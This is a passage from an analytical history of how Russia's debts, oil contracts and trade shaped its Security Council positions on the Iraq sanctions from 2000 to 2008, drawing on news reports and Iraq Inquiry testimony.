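In the late summer of 2000 Russian aircraft began landing at Baghdad's airport, which Iraq had just reopened. In resolution 670 of September 1990, the Council had told states to stop aircraft from carrying cargo to Iraq, except food and medical supplies. Russia and France argued that passenger flights were therefore legal and that states only had to notify the Sanctions Committee. The United States and Britain argued that the committee had to approve each flight.

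Russia treated approval for its flights to Iraq as unnecessary, which let it avoid the UN sanctions committee, where a single American objection could have blocked a flight. The flights made Iraq less isolated and pleased its government. But Russia could not use the same argument to pump oil at West Qurna-2 or collect its loans, because the sanctions explicitly banned Iraqi exports and sending money to Iraq.

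### Did Russia's position follow its money?

If new claims changed Russia's policy, its demands should have grown when the claims did.

| Date | Russia's claims | What Russia did next |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | Unpaid debt, no contract for West Qurna-2 | Asked the United States to ease the oil ban, then proposed a decision by about May 1995 |
| February 1996 | Iraq reaffirmed its promise to repay $7 billion, and a Russian official confirmed $10 billion of deals | Urged faster removal of sanctions in May 1997 |
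| March to May 1997 | Iraq signed and ratified the Lukoil contract | Accepted a warning to Iraq in June but refused a travel ban |
| September 1997 | Russia joined the Paris Club and accepted a discount on Soviet-era claims | Abstained in October, then voted for the travel ban and promised Iraq to seek a "quick lifting" in November |

Russia's demands barely grew between 1994 and 1997. In October 1994, it wanted a decision on the oil ban "without imposing further conditions". In November 1997, eight months after Lukoil signed its contract, Russia wanted the ban lifted "without additional conditions" but no longer named a deadline. That same month, it voted to punish Iraqi officials. The contract may have made Russia more persistent, but the policy predated it.

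The debt's influence is harder to test by comparing dates, because Russia was owed the money throughout. The debt could help explain a constant policy, but how much it contributed can't be determined from the dates alone. The dates of the contract are also ambiguous, because Iraq chose partners partly for their political usefulness and may have picked Lukoil because Russia already opposed the sanctions.

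As a second test, the table compares Russia with other members of the Council. It shows their votes on resolution 1134 beside the debts and oil projects that the Washington Institute listed a month after the vote. The debts are those at the end of 1990.

| Council member | Financial ties to Iraq | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $5 billion owed, oil contract signed | Abstained |
| France | $4.7 billion owed, two fields promised | Abstained |
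| China | Oil contract signed | Abstained |
| Egypt, Kenya | None listed | Abstained |
| Japan | $3 billion owed, companies in talks | In favour |
| United States | $2 billion owed, companies interested | In favour |
| United Kingdom | $1.7 billion owed, companies interested or in talks | In favour |
| South Korea | Companies in talks | In favour |
| Six other members | None listed | In favour |

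All three countries to which Iraq had given or promised an oil field abstained. Debt predicts the votes less well, since Japan was owed $3 billion and still helped sponsor the resolution. Egypt and Kenya also abstained, with no listed stake, so a government could reach Russia's position without having Russia's oil contracts or loans. Kenya's delegate gave much the same reason as Lavrov, that the text did not reflect the inspectors' balanced reports. One vote cannot show whether oil or debt influenced the countries' positions, particularly when Iraq was rewarding its friends with oil fields.

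### Status, force and the suffering of Iraqis

Russia had at least three other reasons to want the sanctions eased. The best supported is its fear of American military power. It bargained over threats of force in both 1997 and 1999, even though winning those arguments earned its companies nothing. Sokov, writing during the bombing, attributed the harsh Russian reaction to concern that the United States was using force without restraint. Yeltsin complained similarly to Clinton about NATO's plans to act without regard to Security Council decisions. Russia's veto mattered less, in Iraq or anywhere else, if the United States could act without the Council's approval.

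Prestige also mattered to Russia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Doesn't Play 2nd String* quotes a Moscow commentator who complained in 1994 that the West refused to recognize Russia's success with Iraq. The article attributes much of the policy to "hard cash" as well as pride. Both motives led Russia to try to mediate an end to the sanctions, which would have brought it credit and perhaps money.

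Of Russia's possible motives, humanitarian concern is the most difficult to separate from commerce. Kozyrev told the Council that sanctions should not fall hardest on the people least able to change their government's conduct, and Yeltsin spoke to Clinton about Iraqis' hardships. Both may well have been sincere, but Russia's proposed remedy was to let Iraq sell more oil, which would also have helped Russian traders and creditors.

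Russia's priorities are clearer in two episodes when its interests conflicted. Both times it put its relations with Washington ahead of its claims on Iraq. In November 1997 it risked Iraq's goodwill by voting for the travel ban. In December 1998, at the height of the quarrel over the bombing, Yeltsin asked for help with the IMF but did not mention the sanctions in that conversation. These choices fit the estimate that a serious quarrel with Washington could cost the Russian state more than it stood to gain from lifting the sanctions.

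Russia also never passed a law to withdraw from the sanctions, despite support for withdrawal in the Duma. This is limited evidence that Russia acted on principle, because it also had practical reasons not to withdraw. A Russian withdrawal would not have given Iraq access to the UN's escrow account or to most of the world's oil market, so Iraq would still have struggled to earn the money it owed. It would also have endangered the oil-for-food contracts that Russian companies already held, and encouraged other governments to ignore Security Council decisions, which would have made Russia's veto less useful.

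## Iraqi and American offers for Russia's vote, 2001 and 2002

In 2001 and 2002, Iraq and the United States competed for Russia's vote on a plan to change the sanctions without ending them. Each could give Russian companies business or withhold it, and officials were unusually open about this. These two years are therefore the best available test of whether Russia's financial interests influenced its votes.

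### The smart sanctions plan

By early 2001 the sanctions were losing support, and many governments blamed the United States for the suffering of Iraqi civilians. Colin Powell, the new US Secretary of State, told the Senate in March that the UN part of his Iraq policy was "falling apart", according to *UN Watch* (2002), a history of the negotiations by the British group Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq.

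In May Britain, with American support, proposed a draft resolution on Iraq's imports, most of which needed the Sanctions Committee's approval. Under the draft, Iraq could import any civilian product without approval unless it was on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, which the committee would still review. Wagner's *UN Security Council Not Likely To Agree on Iraqi Sanctions* describes three sources for the list: items that UN inspectors had linked to banned weapons, the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinate their export controls), and further items proposed by the United States.

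With the rest of the plan, the United States wanted to bring Iraq's income from smuggled oil into the UN's escrow account. Iraq smuggled out about $1 billion worth of oil a year, according to *Russia Said to Block US-British Plan on Iraq* (Woodall, 2001). The United States proposed approved border crossings and tighter limits on who could buy Iraqi oil, according to *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime* (Wagner, 2002). Neighbouring countries would have received compensation for lost trade, probably from the escrow account.

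Iraq opposed the plan even though it would have made imports easier. Smuggling gave Saddam Hussein money he could spend without UN approval, and the plan put that money at risk. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq suggests that Iraq also objected because it expected the United States to keep the sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. On this view, Iraq's best hope was that governments would stop enforcing the sanctions, and they would have been less likely to do so if a reform restored the sanctions' reputation. On 17 June Tariq Aziz wrote that Iraq would have nothing to do with any resolution containing the plan, whichever country sponsored it.

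Iraq's neighbours did not want UN monitors on their borders either. Syria's trade with Iraq was worth nearly $1 billion a year, and Jordan's economy depended on cheap Iraqi crude, according to Iraq Oil Forum's *Iraq-Russia* (2001). By 26 June the sponsors had largely given in. James Cunningham, the acting American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the draft now asked the neighbours only to keep consulting the Secretary-General, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. The draft was now mostly a proposal to free civilian trade.

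### Russia's veto threat, June 2001

Russia initially endorsed the plan's principles by voting with the rest of the Council on 1 June for resolution 1352. The resolution extended the oil-for-food programme to 3 July and stated the Council's intention to adopt new arrangements from 4 July to speed up civilian imports and stop Iraq from earning oil money outside the escrow account. On 16 June Presidents Bush and Putin held a friendly first summit in Slovenia.

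A week later Russia changed course. Over the weekend of 23 June, Igor Ivanov wrote to Powell that the plan was "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests in Iraq" and that Russia could not allow it to pass, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Blocks Iraq Resolution, Offers Own Draft*. Woodall reports that Ivanov avoided the word "veto", but that diplomats on the Council had no doubt he was threatening one.

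On 25 June, Russian lawmakers and oil companies, including Lukoil, Slavneft and the pipeline operator Transneft, sent Putin an appeal against the plan. They claimed it would force Russian companies "to totally end their activities on the Iraq market". The appeal came after Ivanov's letter and so cannot have caused it, although the companies may well have lobbied the government earlier. On the same day, Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said Iraq would favour Russian firms in return for Russia's opposition to the plan.

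Sergey Lavrov told the Security Council on 26 June that smart sanctions could damage the legitimate trade of many countries, including Russia. He objected that vague entries on the goods list would let the committee block energy and oil projects. He also said that the draft contained nothing on investment and would freeze the sanctions in place with no progress on disarmament. Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, replied that nobody should let "national economic self-interest" delay help for Iraqis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime*.

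Lavrov then introduced a rival draft that would have suspended sanctions indefinitely once weapons inspectors returned to Iraq (McMahon, RFE/RL, 2001). The inspectors would have had sixty days after resuming work to list Iraq's remaining disarmament tasks. The draft would also have moved money from the escrow account to the Iraqi government, which the United States and Britain opposed. Even if the Council had adopted the proposal, it had little chance of working because Iraq was refusing to admit inspectors.

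On 3 July the Council dropped the plan for the time being and renewed the oil-for-food programme for five months, by fifteen votes to none. At the UN Security Council's *4344th meeting* (2001), Cunningham said that four of the five permanent members supported the goods list and that the Council would have adopted the new approach that day "save for the threat of a veto". He preferred not to force a vote because, he said, a veto would have ended the negotiations and given Iraq a victory.

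Russian diplomats argued over the wording of the renewal until the last moment and removed all but one indirect reference to smart sanctions, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Nixes British-U.S. “Smart Sanctions” Plan*. Iraq had stopped its UN-approved oil exports on 4 June in protest at the plan, and resumed them on 10 July. The Security Council passed the renewal unanimously, so the official record does not show that Russia had just defeated a plan that nearly every other member supported.

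### Why Russia blocked an easing of sanctions

Russia had complained for years about American holds and the suffering of Iraqi civilians, and the plan would have reduced both. Lavrov told the Council that the status quo was unacceptable, according to extracts published by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. Russia's threat to veto the plan nevertheless kept the status quo in place.

The plan's terms do not explain the oil companies' alarm. Iraq would still have chosen its own suppliers and could have bought more from them with less delay. Tighter rules on oil buyers might have hurt some Russian middlemen, but only the Iraqi government could have driven Russian business out of Iraq, by giving the contracts to someone else.

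Sir John Sawers, Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser until 2001, told the Iraq Inquiry in December 2009 that, as Britain understood it, Iraq "threatened to cut off all Russia's contracts" if Russia agreed to the change. He said senior Russians were "fairly open with us about that".

Sawers was recalling, eight years later, what Russians had told the British about an Iraqi threat, and his government had supported the plan that Russia blocked. But his account fits the evidence from the time. Ivanov had given commercial reasons in writing, and Iraq's ambassador had publicly promised the reward that accompanied the threat. Just before the July vote, Vladimir Zhirinovsky led a group of Russian lawmakers and businessmen to Baghdad. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Iraqi officials told them that oil exports would resume only if the plan failed.

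Iraq had also shown that it would punish companies for their government's positions. French firms' earnings there had fallen sharply over the previous year as France became less accommodating. After France backed the goods list, Iraq broke off talks with TotalFinaElf over the Nahr Umr field and offered it to Russia, according to Energy Intelligence.

Greenstock gave the inquiry a less commercial explanation. He said the Russians would not accept revised sanctions that gave Iraq no clear steps for getting them lifted. Lavrov had raised the same objection in public, and it was a serious one. But in May 2002 Russia voted for a revised plan that also set no new steps or date for ending the sanctions. Unless the danger of war had changed Russia's position, the lack of clear steps cannot have been the main obstacle in 2001.

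Iraq soon rewarded Russia with more trade. In November a Russian deputy foreign minister, Aleksandr Saltanov, put trade with Iraq under the latest phase of the programme at $1.3 billion, more than twice the figure for the previous phase (Jamestown Foundation, *Russia and U.S. Stay Deadlocked on “Smart Sanctions” Plan*, 2001). By January 2002 Russia had become Iraq's largest supplier under the programme (Lynch, *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer*, 2002). Some of the increase in trade may have had other causes, since Iraq had exported unusually little oil early in the previous phase.

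If Russian suppliers' profit margins were 5 to 20 percent, as assumed earlier, an extra $650 million of trade earned them $33 million to $130 million in a few months. This was modest for the Russian state, but large for the companies that signed the appeal to Putin and the others competing for Iraqi orders.

### Current trade and future claims

The events of June 2001 are strong evidence that Russia acted to protect its trade, and weaker evidence that the Soviet-era debt or the Lukoil contract influenced its position. Iraq could cut Russia's current orders within weeks, but it could not repay the debt or let Russia earn money from the oil field while the sanctions lasted. The published parts of Ivanov's letter don't mention the debt or the contract.

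The claims did give Russian companies one reason of their own to dislike the plan. If easier civilian trade had quietened criticism of the sanctions, the United States could have kept them for longer. At the discount rate and cancellation risk assumed earlier, each extra year of waiting cut the value of the $3.5 billion West Qurna-2 contract by about a fifth, or roughly $700 million. That was far more than a year's profit from Russian trade under the programme. But this loss was speculative, unlike Iraq's immediate threat, because the United States could veto the removal of the sanctions with or without the plan.

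Russia also passed over a proposal that could have helped Lukoil directly. A French draft of June 2001 would have let foreign companies invest in Iraq's oil industry, subject to the Council's approval. China supported this, and several elected members also called for foreign investment. If the Council had agreed, Lukoil might have started work at West Qurna-2 with the sanctions still in force. Lavrov criticized the British draft for leaving out investment, but Russia put its effort into its own draft, which would have suspended the sanctions altogether. The Council did not discuss the Russian draft. If Russia had cared above all about the oil field, it would probably have pushed harder for the French draft, though the United States might have rejected that too.

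The best achievable outcome for Russian business as a whole was for the oil-for-food programme to continue unchanged. The Jamestown Foundation observed in November 2001 that Russia stood to gain if the sanctions ended or the programme stayed the same, but could lose many of its contracts by accepting smart sanctions. Russia could not end the sanctions, but it could veto any change to the programme.

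### Contracts released from hold

The United States could also reward Russian companies, by lifting its holds on their contracts with Iraq. At the end of May 2001, $3.7 billion worth of contracts were on hold, most of them blocked by the United States. Releasing them cost American taxpayers nothing, since the UN paid suppliers out of Iraq's oil revenue. Iraq used the same revenue to reward Russian companies when it chose them as suppliers.

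| Date | Contracts | Step in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2001 | 410 contracts from various countries, worth $703.5 million | Russia had just accepted a one-month extension |
| Late June 2001 | Chinese contracts worth more than $80 million | China accepted the goods list on 29 June |
| January 2002 | A Russian contract worth $147 million, with $60 million more promised | Talks with Russia on the goods list |
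| Late March 2002 | About $740 million of Russian contracts due for release | Russia accepted the contents of the list |

The figures for the first release come from UN News. In *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of U.S. Policy on Iraq*, Lynch (2001) puts the total at $800 million and reports that more than $200 million of it went to companies from Russia, China, France and Tunisia, all Council members at the time. The United States announced the release within hours of Russia dropping its objection to the short extension.

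Lynch, who obtained internal UN records, shows that the Chinese release was a package of contracts, not the single $80 million telecommunications contract that some accounts describe. On 28 June the United States lifted holds on nine telecommunications and oil contracts worth nearly $60 million, including $28 million of mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had accused of helping Iraq improve its air defences. The United States had released another $20 million of Chinese contracts earlier that week.

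The next day China joined Britain, France and the United States in accepting the goods list. A senior American official denied any "quid pro quo" and said the releases were meant to show the whole Council how the new system would work. But China's deputy ambassador, Shen Guofang, said the United States had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". The timing also makes the denial hard to accept in full, even if American experts had checked the Huawei contract for military risks, as officials said.

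The same method did not win over Russia that summer. The June releases helped only with a one-month extension, and Russia had to weigh them against the possible loss of all its business in Iraq. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* suggested that the Kremlin wanted more, namely the rescheduling of Russia's own debts to Western governments, but there is little evidence for this. Notte (2017) studied four cases from 2003 onwards in *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East* and found that Russia seldom made its cooperation depend on American favours on other matters. Her findings make such a bargain in 2001 less likely but do not rule it out, because her cases come after the smart sanctions talks.

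### How Russia came to accept the plan

Relations between Russia and the United States improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but their positions on Iraq changed more slowly. As late as 26 November, Powell failed to persuade Ivanov by telephone. Three days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1382, which renewed the oil-for-food programme for 180 days and attached a goods list due to take effect on 30 May 2002, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001). The Council could still refine the list before then, which gave Russia six months to negotiate.

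Those negotiations covered both the goods list and Russian contracts. By January 2002, the United States was blocking about $900 million worth of these contracts. It released a $147 million contract held by Technopromexport, a Russian power-equipment company, on 9 January, and made clear that it would release more if Russia endorsed the list. One diplomat told Lynch that Russia would be "rewarded by the Americans" for agreeing and probably "punished by the Iraqis". Russian officials brought company representatives to talks in Washington to meet the American technical experts.

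John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, and his Russian counterparts agreed on the contents of the list in Moscow on 28 March. Yuri Fedotov of the Russian Foreign Ministry said the agreement would free $740 million in Russian contracts, according to a New York Times report quoted by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost* reports that both sides gave a similar figure, more than $700 million of the $860 million in blocked Russian contracts.

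Not all of that money was released before the Council voted. Graham-Brown, in *Sanctions Renewed on Iraq*, puts the releases in late March at just over $200 million. On 14 May PBS (2002) was still reporting that more than $700 million of Russian contracts could go ahead because of the new rules. Most likely, the United States lifted some holds at once and Russia expected the rest to follow.

Wolf insisted that the holds had been "apolitical" and served only to stop military exports. A diplomat told the Financial Times that lifting them was the boldest American move yet to "buy political agreement". At the same 5 to 20 percent margin, Russian companies would have earned $37 million to $148 million on $740 million of sales, about as much as they had gained from the extra Iraqi trade in late 2001. Iraq could repeat its offer every six months, but the United States could release a contract only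 once.

On 14 May 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1409 by fifteen votes to none. Russia was one of the sponsors, according to United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). The new procedure worked as follows:

1. A supplier's government sent the contract to the UN office that ran the programme.
2. UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency had ten working days to check it against the goods list. If they did nothing, the contract went ahead.
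3. If they found a listed item, only that item went to the Sanctions Committee. The supplier could deliver the rest.

The change gave Russian exporters a lasting benefit because the United States, which had been blocking $5.2 billion worth of goods, could now stop only items on the list. By accepting the plan, Russia also weakened the leverage Washington had been using against it.

The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that the Council left out the measures against smuggling, which Iraq's neighbours had resisted. Their removal made the plan less harmful to Iraq and so less risky for Russia to accept. In November Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, had threatened to end the oil-for-food programme if the Council adopted smart sanctions. But Iraq accepted the new rules two days after the vote, and there was no mass cancellation of Russian contracts.

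The releases alone cannot explain Russia's change of position, because the text had also changed and the United States was now talking about attacking Iraq. Alexander Pikayev, a military specialist in Moscow, told Baker (2002, *US and Russia*) that Russia was making concessions on sanctions in the hope of delaying or diverting an attack. Dmitri Trenin, another Moscow analyst, thought Russia wanted a deal under which a new government in Baghdad would honour Iraq's obligations. If Trenin was right, the debt and the oil contracts were by then a reason for Russia to move closer to Washington.

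### The $40 billion plan

Iraq made its largest offer in the summer of 2002. In August its ambassador in Moscow, Abbas Khalaf, said the two countries were close to signing a five-year economic plan worth $40 billion. The plan covered oil, electricity, railways, irrigation and farming, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia, Iraq Near Economic Accord*.

The figure was far larger than the value of the business behind it. RFE/RL (2002) reported that the draft, which Iraq had given Russia in April 2001, listed about 70 projects. MEES's *Russia-Iraq Economic Cooperation Deal Mirrors Earlier Protocols* (2002) compared it to agreements the two countries had signed since the 1970s, which usually named possible areas of work and left the details for later.

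Iraq could not have paid for the plan under the sanctions. The plan would have cost $8 billion a year if its $40 billion were spread evenly over five years. Iraq was exporting about $10 billion of oil a year under the UN programme, and a quarter of that went to war compensation. The remaining $7.5 billion would not have covered the plan, even before Iraq bought any food or medicine. Russia could collect most of the money from the plan, like the money from the debt and the Lukoil contract, only if the sanctions ended. Sergei Karaganov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst, expected the plan to fall through because Iraq did not have the money. The two governments had still not signed it in December.

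### Who had leverage over whom

On 3 September 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, completed a paper called *Iraqi Trade: A Tool of Influence*. The Iraq Inquiry published extracts. The committee concluded that Iraq used its contracts, including rights to oil and gas after the sanctions, to win political support. The removal in 1999 of the ceiling on Iraqi oil sales had made this much easier, because Iraq had more business to give out.

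The committee found that Iraq used trade to press Russia for support, while Russia used its political importance to extract business from Iraq. But it judged that Russia was the dominant partner, with "the greater leverage" at that time. Iraq's position had worsened since 2001, when, by Sawers's account, it had dictated terms to Russia. It now faced a possible invasion and had few other powerful friends, so cutting Russia off would have been far more dangerous than before.

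The committee also described Russia's view that contracts which depended on an end to the sanctions might be worthless if Saddam Hussein fell, because a new government might not honour them. Russia's policy was "to hope for the best and plan for the worst", according to *Development of UK strategy and options, late July to 14 September 2002*. It might use its signed contracts to bargain for compensation if the United States overthrew the regime.

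The committee added that Iraqi bribes to Russian officials, politicians and oil lobbyists had helped build a pro-Iraqi lobby. But Russia was also losing patience with Iraq's refusal to readmit inspectors. It regarded their return as the best way to avoid a war and end the sanctions.

### Russia's vote for resolution 1441

Iraq agreed on 16 September to let inspectors return. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Putin told Tony Blair three days later that it would be wrong to debate a new resolution before seeing how the inspectors got on. The United States produced a draft the next day anyway, and Blair flew to Moscow in October to try to persuade Russia to support it.

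Sergei Yastrzhembsky, an aide to Putin, said that Russia's position on Iraq could not be separated from its interests there, and mentioned both the oil concessions and a debt of $8 billion to $10 billion, The Independent reported. Blair stressed the need to take Russia's economic and diplomatic interests seriously "at the top table", according to Dawn's *Putin calls for proof on Iraq’s WMD*. But before the trip he told the BBC that Russian cooperation was not "a question of price tags", RFE/RL reported.

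On 8 November Russia and the rest of the Council voted unanimously for resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. Russia had helped to keep that phrase out of a resolution in 1997. In return for its vote, Russia had obtained changes to the text. The Council would meet again to consider what to do if the inspectors reported obstruction, and the resolution did not explicitly authorize an attack.

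Russia's vote went against Iraq's wishes but did not clearly harm Russia's financial interests. Inspections offered some chance of avoiding a war that could have ended Russia's contracts. If Russia had vetoed the resolution and the United States had attacked anyway, Russian creditors and oil companies would have had to ask a hostile US government for help.

Russia's 2001 veto threat had already increased that danger. Carne Ross, a British diplomat at the UN during the smart sanctions talks, told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia's obstruction had made Washington more suspicious of the Security Council. Americans who wanted to bypass the UN could point out that Russia had blocked the United States even when it was trying to ease the sanctions. To protect a few years of trade, Russia had helped weaken the Council, where it held a veto.

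### Lukoil's search for guarantees

Lukoil said it was seeking guarantees from Moscow and Washington that American oil companies would not take West Qurna-2 if the United States removed Saddam Hussein, according to Dawn. Its president, Vagit Alekperov, reportedly said Moscow had assured him the company would keep the field.

Washington offered much less than Baghdad. In late November, after the vote on resolution 1441, President Bush told Russian television that if Iraq's government changed, Russia's economic interests would "be taken into account". Balmforth (2002), in *Iraq Snubs Moscow*, describes this as an effort to calm Putin's fears. Bush did not mention Lukoil or promise that any contract would survive.

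The search made sense for Lukoil, which needed the goodwill of whoever would rule Iraq when the sanctions ended. In 1997 that had meant pleasing Saddam Hussein, but by late 2002 it meant reaching an understanding with the people who might replace him. That gave Saddam a reason to cancel the contract while he was still in power.

### Why Iraq cancelled West Qurna-2

Iraq cancelled the contract on 9 December 2002, in a letter from a deputy oil minister to Alekperov. Lukoil's spokesman asked how "a petty bureaucrat" could undo an agreement that Iraq's parliament had made law.

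Iraqi officials said they cancelled the contract because Lukoil had done no work. The oil minister, Amir Rashid, said that Iraq was free to cancel when a company neglected its drilling obligations for a long time. The complaint had some basis in the contract, although the sanctions barred Lukoil from developing the field. But Alekperov pointed out that the situation at West Qurna had not changed in two or three years. The lack of work had given Iraq grounds to cancel at almost any time, so it does not explain why Iraq cancelled in December 2002.

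Alekperov said that Iraq was punishing Russia for its vote. The timing is consistent with this, since Iraq cancelled Lukoil's contract a month after resolution 1441. But the explanation also served Lukoil, which had a stronger case for government help if it had lost the field because of Russia's diplomacy. In the same interview, Alekperov called on Putin to defend the company's interests. He also predicted that Iraq would treat Chinese companies the same way, but China's state oil company kept its contract for the Al-Ahdab field even though China had also voted for the resolution.

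The remaining explanation is that Iraq had found out about Lukoil's contacts with its enemies. Energy Intelligence reported that Iraq ended the deal after learning that the company was trying to secure its position under a different government. Al Bawaba's *Lukoil’s loss of Iraqi oilfield contract final* (2003) refers to quiet talks with the United States and the Iraqi opposition. According to a trade newsletter that Balmforth cites, Alekperov's remarks about Moscow's assurances finally prompted Iraq to end the deal.

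Distrust of Lukoil best fits Iraq's later behaviour. Iraq wanted another Russian company to replace Lukoil, and in January it signed new oil agreements with Russian firms, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to punish Russia for its vote. The evidence is mostly trade-press reporting from unnamed sources, and the two motives could have overlapped. Resolution 1441 may have convinced Iraq that the contract was no longer winning it much Russian support, which would have made it easier to act on its anger at Lukoil.

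In a brief of 14 December, the CIA suggested that Iraq might be putting pressure on Moscow just before the Council discussed Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes, when Iraq would most need Russian support. A deputy minister had signed the letter, so Iraq could withdraw it more easily than one signed by a more senior official. The agency thought Baghdad might then hint privately that Russia could have the deal back, depending on its position in the Council.

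The agency was partly right. Iraq kept offering oil to Russia in the following weeks, but through new agreements with other companies. In February 2003 Samir al-Najm, the acting oil minister, said the Lukoil matter was closed. Iraq may have meant the cancellation as a bargaining move and hardened its position later, or it may never have intended to give the field back to Lukoil.

Cancelling was a risky way to put pressure on Russia. The threat to cancel had given Russia a reason to be helpful, but once Iraq carried it out, Russia had less to lose by voting against Iraq. An unnamed Russian official responded that the cancellation removed one of the main reasons for Russia to oppose military action. The CIA read this response as a counterthreat.

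### Russia's stance in early 2003

Iraq still hoped for a Russian veto. On 10 February al-Najm said in Baghdad that he expected Russia to use its veto "to prevent military aggression". He also listed the fields that Russian companies were to develop, including Nahr Umr, Rafidain and Gharaf, and said that Russian firms would get special consideration for West Qurna.

On 5 March 2003 the foreign ministers of Russia, France and Germany declared that they would not let a resolution authorizing force pass. Two days later the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a revised draft under which Iraq would soon be considered to have missed its final opportunity to disarm, as the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* describes.

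Euromoney's *Money talks in relations with Iraq* argues that Russia "followed the money" when it had to choose between Washington and Baghdad. Russia's oil-for-food trade did depend on Saddam Hussein's government, and a new government might have repudiated Russia's remaining contracts. But Russia opposed the war even after losing its most valuable contract, a loss that the official had warned in December would weaken its reasons for doing so. Germany, which Iraq had promised no oil field, took the same position, and Russia had resisted American uses of force throughout the 1990s. The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March without a vote, so Russia never had to cast the veto that al-Najm had asked for.

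## What Russia recovered after sanctions ended in 2003

The UN Security Council lifted the trade sanctions on Iraq on 22 May 2003, two months after the US-led invasion began, and Russia voted in favour. After that, sanctions no longer stopped Iraq from repaying its Soviet-era loans or Lukoil from developing West Qurna-2. But in 2008 Russia settled for 7 percent of the debt, and Lukoil got the field only by winning an auction in 2009, on much worse terms than those in its 1997 contract.

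### Resolution 1483

After the invasion the United States controlled Iraq and wanted to export its oil, but the 1990 embargo still applied. Only the Security Council could end it, so Russia could use its veto to keep it in place. At a press conference with Tony Blair outside Moscow in late April, Putin insisted that the UN establish whether Iraq had any banned weapons left before sanctions ended. The United States had used the same test for years to keep the sanctions in force.

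Russia got little for giving up this power. The sponsors of resolution 1483 gave the oil-for-food programme six months to wind down instead of the four in their first draft, which suited Russian suppliers with unfinished contracts. They also gave the UN a somewhat larger role in Iraq. But the resolution has no clause protecting pre-war oil contracts. Fourteen members voted for it, and Syria was absent.

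Russia had little leverage to ask for more. Permission to export Iraqi oil was due to run out on 3 June, and a Russian veto of the resolution would have ended Iraq's only lawful income from oil. It would also have antagonized the government that now controlled Iraq's oil ministry, which would decide what happened to Lukoil's field.

| Clause of resolution 1483 | Effect on Russia's interests |
|---|---|
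| Ended the trade and financial bans, except on arms | Iraq could lawfully repay Russia, and Lukoil could lawfully work in Iraq |
| Closed the oil-for-food programme within six months | Russian traders lost their favoured access to Iraqi oil and orders |
| Sent oil revenue to a new Development Fund for Iraq | The United States and Britain, as occupying powers, controlled the spending |
| Cut the share for war compensation from 25 to 5 percent | Iraq had more money, in principle, for old debts |
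| Shielded Iraqi oil and its proceeds from creditors until the end of 2007 | Nobody could seize them to enforce a loan or an arbitration award |
| Welcomed creditors' readiness to deal with the debt | Russia would have to settle alongside the rest of the Paris Club |

The end of sanctions affected Russian traders first. UN staff and the occupation authorities reviewed the approved import contracts to decide which goods Iraq still needed. They also asked suppliers to remove the markup, commonly 10 percent, that had covered kickbacks to the old government. Russian companies could still earn money from the surviving contracts, but the Oil-for-Food programme closed on 21 November 2003, and Iraq no longer had a government that chose suppliers based on their countries' positions in the Security Council.

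For the debt and the oil field, Iraq's legal protection from creditors mattered most. No court could seize Iraqi crude before it passed to its first buyer, or the money from its sale. Lukoil had talked of taking its dispute to arbitration in Geneva, but even if it had won, it could not have collected the award from oil, Iraq's only large export. The Russian government could refuse to forgive its loans, but refusing would not bring in any money. The Security Council linked the protection to the restructuring of Iraq's debt and later extended it to the middle of 2011.

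### What the Paris Club agreed

The Paris Club took until November 2004 to agree on how much of Iraq's debt to cancel. The United States wanted to cancel nearly all of it, while France and Germany preferred about half. The club settled on 80 percent, or about $31 billion of the $39 billion that Iraq owed its 19 members, according to JURIST's *International creditors cancel most of Iraq debt* (2004).

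The reduction came in three phases. The creditors would cancel 30 percent at once, another 30 percent when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved a standard lending programme for Iraq, and the last 20 percent after Iraq had completed three years under such programmes. Iraq would repay the remaining 20 percent over 23 years, including a six-year grace period.

Each creditor still had to sign its own agreement with Iraq on these common terms, and Russia did not do so until 11 February 2008. Finance Minister Alexei Kudrin said that day that Russia would write off $11.1 billion of the $12.9 billion immediately and another $900 million in the next few years. Iraq would repay the last $900 million over 17 years (Korsunskaya, 2008, *Russia sees Iraqi oil deal revival in debt write-off*, Reuters).

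The three phases produce exactly Kudrin's figures, if Russia first applied its probable 65 percent discount on Soviet-era claims:

| Step | Cancelled | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Total claim | | $12.9 billion |
| 65 percent discount on Soviet-era claims | $8.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| First two phases, 60 percent of $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Last phase, 20 percent of $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

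The first two cancellations add up to Kudrin's $11.1 billion. The 17 years also match the club's repayment period, which is 23 years minus a six-year grace period. Russia therefore gave Iraq only the standard terms, although Kudrin presented the result as a large concession. Korsunskaya writes that Moscow had "already forgiven" most of the debt before that day. This probably refers to the promise Russia made with the other creditors in 2004, because $12.9 billion is more than any earlier estimate of the whole debt.

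The Paris Club granted the last phase of debt relief in December 2008, after the IMF approved the final review of Iraq's programme. This left Iraq owing the club's members $7.8 billion, including $900 million, or about 12 percent, to Russia.

### What $900 million over 17 years was worth

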